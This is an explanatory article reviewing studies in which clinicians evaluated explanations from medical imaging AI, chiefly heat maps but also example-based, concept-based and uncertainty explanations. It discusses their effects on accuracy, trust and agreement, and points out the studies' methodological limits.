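Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which clinicians assessed explanations from medical imaging AI. In 37 of them (73%), the explanation scored parts of the input by importance, usually as a heat map. The studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten at high risk of bias. They rated 31 studies at high risk, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk, but these add up to 52, not 51, so one of the counts must be wrong.

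The table shows how often studies that explicitly measured an outcome reported a positive result.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians found the explanation useful | 22 | 91% |
| Clinicians understood it | 33 | 76% |
| Clinicians trusted the AI more | 33 | 73% |
| Decisions improved | 34 | 68% |
| Clinicians accepted fewer of the AI's errors | 6 | 33% |

The 68% for decisions, almost as high as the figure for trust, includes benefits of AI predictions that had nothing to do with explanations, because the reviewers accepted comparisons with unaided reading as well as with AI that gave no explanation. For example, they count the neurosurgeon study as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but say elsewhere that its heat maps brought no significant improvement.

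The studies at low risk of bias were less favourable to heat maps. In one, by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer with increasingly detailed displays, from the AI's confidence to maps of the tumour's location. Accuracy was lower with the more detailed displays than with the simplest, and trust did not change. In another, according to the review, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating real patients and did not change their diagnoses. By contrast, 97 clinicians in a low-risk survey rated Grad-CAM maps as highly understandable and trustworthy, but the survey did not test their diagnoses.

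The reviewers excluded one of the larger experiments because people had designed its explanations by hand. In that experiment, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 mammogram decisions from 92 radiologists and found that heat maps did not make the radiologists less likely to follow incorrect suggestions.

### Studies that found a benefit

The review is more positive about explanations that show examples or name medical features. In a study by Cabitza and colleagues, 16 readers' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases. Specialists benefited most. In a later study by the same group, ten readers were more accurate when the software gave evidence both for and against a diagnosis than when it gave a single prediction.

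Three studies of prostate MRI allow a rough comparison between types of explanation. In two, each with ten radiologists, heat maps and similar displays got poor ratings or did not improve tumour detection. In the third, seven radiologists used an interactive display based on recognised medical features and scored the scans more accurately. These groups are too small to show which type of explanation is better.

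The largest study in the review compared counterfactual images with two kinds of heat map. Its 118 participants, who were not medical experts, rated the counterfactuals higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The reviewers still include them in their total of 861 clinicians. People without medical training may like an altered X-ray because they can easily see what changed, but a radiologist would also have to judge whether the change made medical sense.

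In the neurosurgeon study, residents and fellows also improved more with the AI than attending surgeons did, but this was an effect of the predictions, not the heat maps.

A newer method explains why the AI is unsure instead of why it gave its answer. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, have a program compress each patient's data and then try to reconstruct them. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar data badly. The uncertainty is the total of these errors, with more weight on the items that matter most to the prediction:

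uncertainty = sum of (importance of each item × error in reconstructing it)

In one example, the AI wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. The prediction's uncertainty was 0.916, and 0.48 of it came from the entry "smoker". An oncologist pointed out that the doctor needed to know how much the man smoked, not just whether he did. Knowing the source of the uncertainty gives the doctor a next step, which a red patch on a scan often doesn't.

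Wang and colleagues report that medical experts were more confident in correct predictions and less confident in incorrect ones when they saw such explanations than when they saw only an uncertainty score. This is the right comparison, and the effect is what a doctor needs. But the result is about confidence, and a further test would have to show that diagnoses improve too.

### Whether radiologists see the same thing in a marked area

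A doctor can use a heat map to check an AI only if she can recognise what the map has marked. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) tested this with 36 radiologists at a conference, in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*. The radiologists looked at single images from 20 lung-screening CT scans, half from patients with cancer. The AI had misclassified five of them. The software drew the heat maps with Occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time.

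The radiologists drew rectangles around the highlighted areas and described them in the words they would use in a report. They produced 1,009 descriptions, which the researchers grouped by position into 41 areas. The radiologists agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only five of the 41 areas (12%).

Average agreement between radiologists was 72% for benign cases that the AI had classified correctly and 50% for cancers that it had missed, with the other cases in between. The 12% figure is lower, seemingly because it counts only areas where nearly everyone chose the same label. The areas with almost perfect agreement showed normal anatomy, namely blood vessels and part of the diaphragm or a rib.

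Some of the disagreement probably has little to do with AI. Radiologists often differ over small spots in the lung, and here they could not scroll through the whole scan as they normally would. The study also had no comparison group that described the same areas without colour. Such disagreement would still matter in a clinic. If one radiologist thinks the AI has marked a nodule and another thinks it has marked a vessel, the first may accept a cancer warning that the second rejects.

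The descriptions also did little to help identify false alarms. In the three areas marked on benign scans that the AI had called malignant, most radiologists saw a nodule too. Some used words that suggest cancer, such as "spiculated" (with spiky edges), more often than they did for benign scans the AI had classified correctly. Gandomkar and colleagues conclude that marking the area would not be enough for radiologists to rule out some of these false alarms.

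Their experiment measured agreement about what the heat maps marked but did not test whether the maps improved diagnosis. Asking doctors whether they understand a display is a poor substitute for measuring either. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood six kinds of AI output.

### Radiographers who saw the heat map first

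Radiographers take X-rays, and some also report on them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. They answered first without help, then after seeing a heat map, and finally after seeing the AI's diagnosis with its confidence. The study measured accuracy, changes of mind and trust.

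| Average accuracy | No AI | After the heat map | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

Heat maps made almost no difference to accuracy overall, but accuracy fell significantly on examinations with an abnormality. On these, it dropped from 63.3% to 50.7% among students and from 68.4% to 64.5% among qualified radiographers. Students also said more often than qualified radiographers that a heat map had changed their minds (23.5% of the time, against 14.3%).

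This may be partly because participants saw the heat map before they knew the AI's answer, so they couldn't tell whether a coloured wrist bone had led the AI to report a fracture or a normal wrist. A student who had correctly spotted a fracture might have lost confidence if the colour was somewhere else.

The improvement after the AI's diagnosis is harder to interpret because participants judged the heat maps one image at a time, but judged the AI's diagnosis after seeing all the views of the same injury. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra views, since a fracture can be invisible from one angle.

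The AI also performed very poorly, getting 12 of the 21 examinations right, the same score as a program that called every one normal. Participants seem to have noticed, as their average trust in it fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5. Even so, on the examinations the AI got wrong, students' accuracy was 9.6 points lower at the end than before they saw any AI feedback.

### Surveys of what clinicians like

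Some studies measure mainly whether clinicians approve of an explanation. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that experts trusted the AI more in 86.7% of their evaluations after seeing Grad-CAM maps of blood cells. Its authors warn that this result shows the maps are plausible, not how the network reached its answers.

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiologists in the United Kingdom to judge how far lung cancers had spread. They used PET/CT, which combines a CT scan with a map of how tissues take up a radioactive tracer, and a simulated AI recommended a stage.

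The ten participants tried three kinds of explanation: the importance of different inputs, medical concepts, and general information about how the AI worked. All three made them significantly more willing to adopt the AI than no explanation did. With ten people, the statistical test used gives a significant result only if at least nine lean the same way, assuming nobody is undecided, so the preference was probably strong.

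The radiologists also said that the explanations helped them confirm or challenge the AI. Baskerville and colleagues take this as support for using explanations in human oversight. But the radiologists were rating usefulness, and the neurosurgeons, who also described using heat maps to check the AI, rarely caught its mistakes that way.

Wagner and Schlippe found that clinicians can want explanations without wanting heat maps. In their survey, 88% of participants agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. But for practical use, they rated heat maps lower than no explanation, at 2.42 against 2.64 out of 5. They gave the highest rating, 3.88, to a box around the disease with a written report.

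The survey also included a small test of accuracy, with one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each display. Heat maps led to the most wrong answers. With the favourite display, 32% of participants' diagnoses were still wrong and another 20% were partly wrong.
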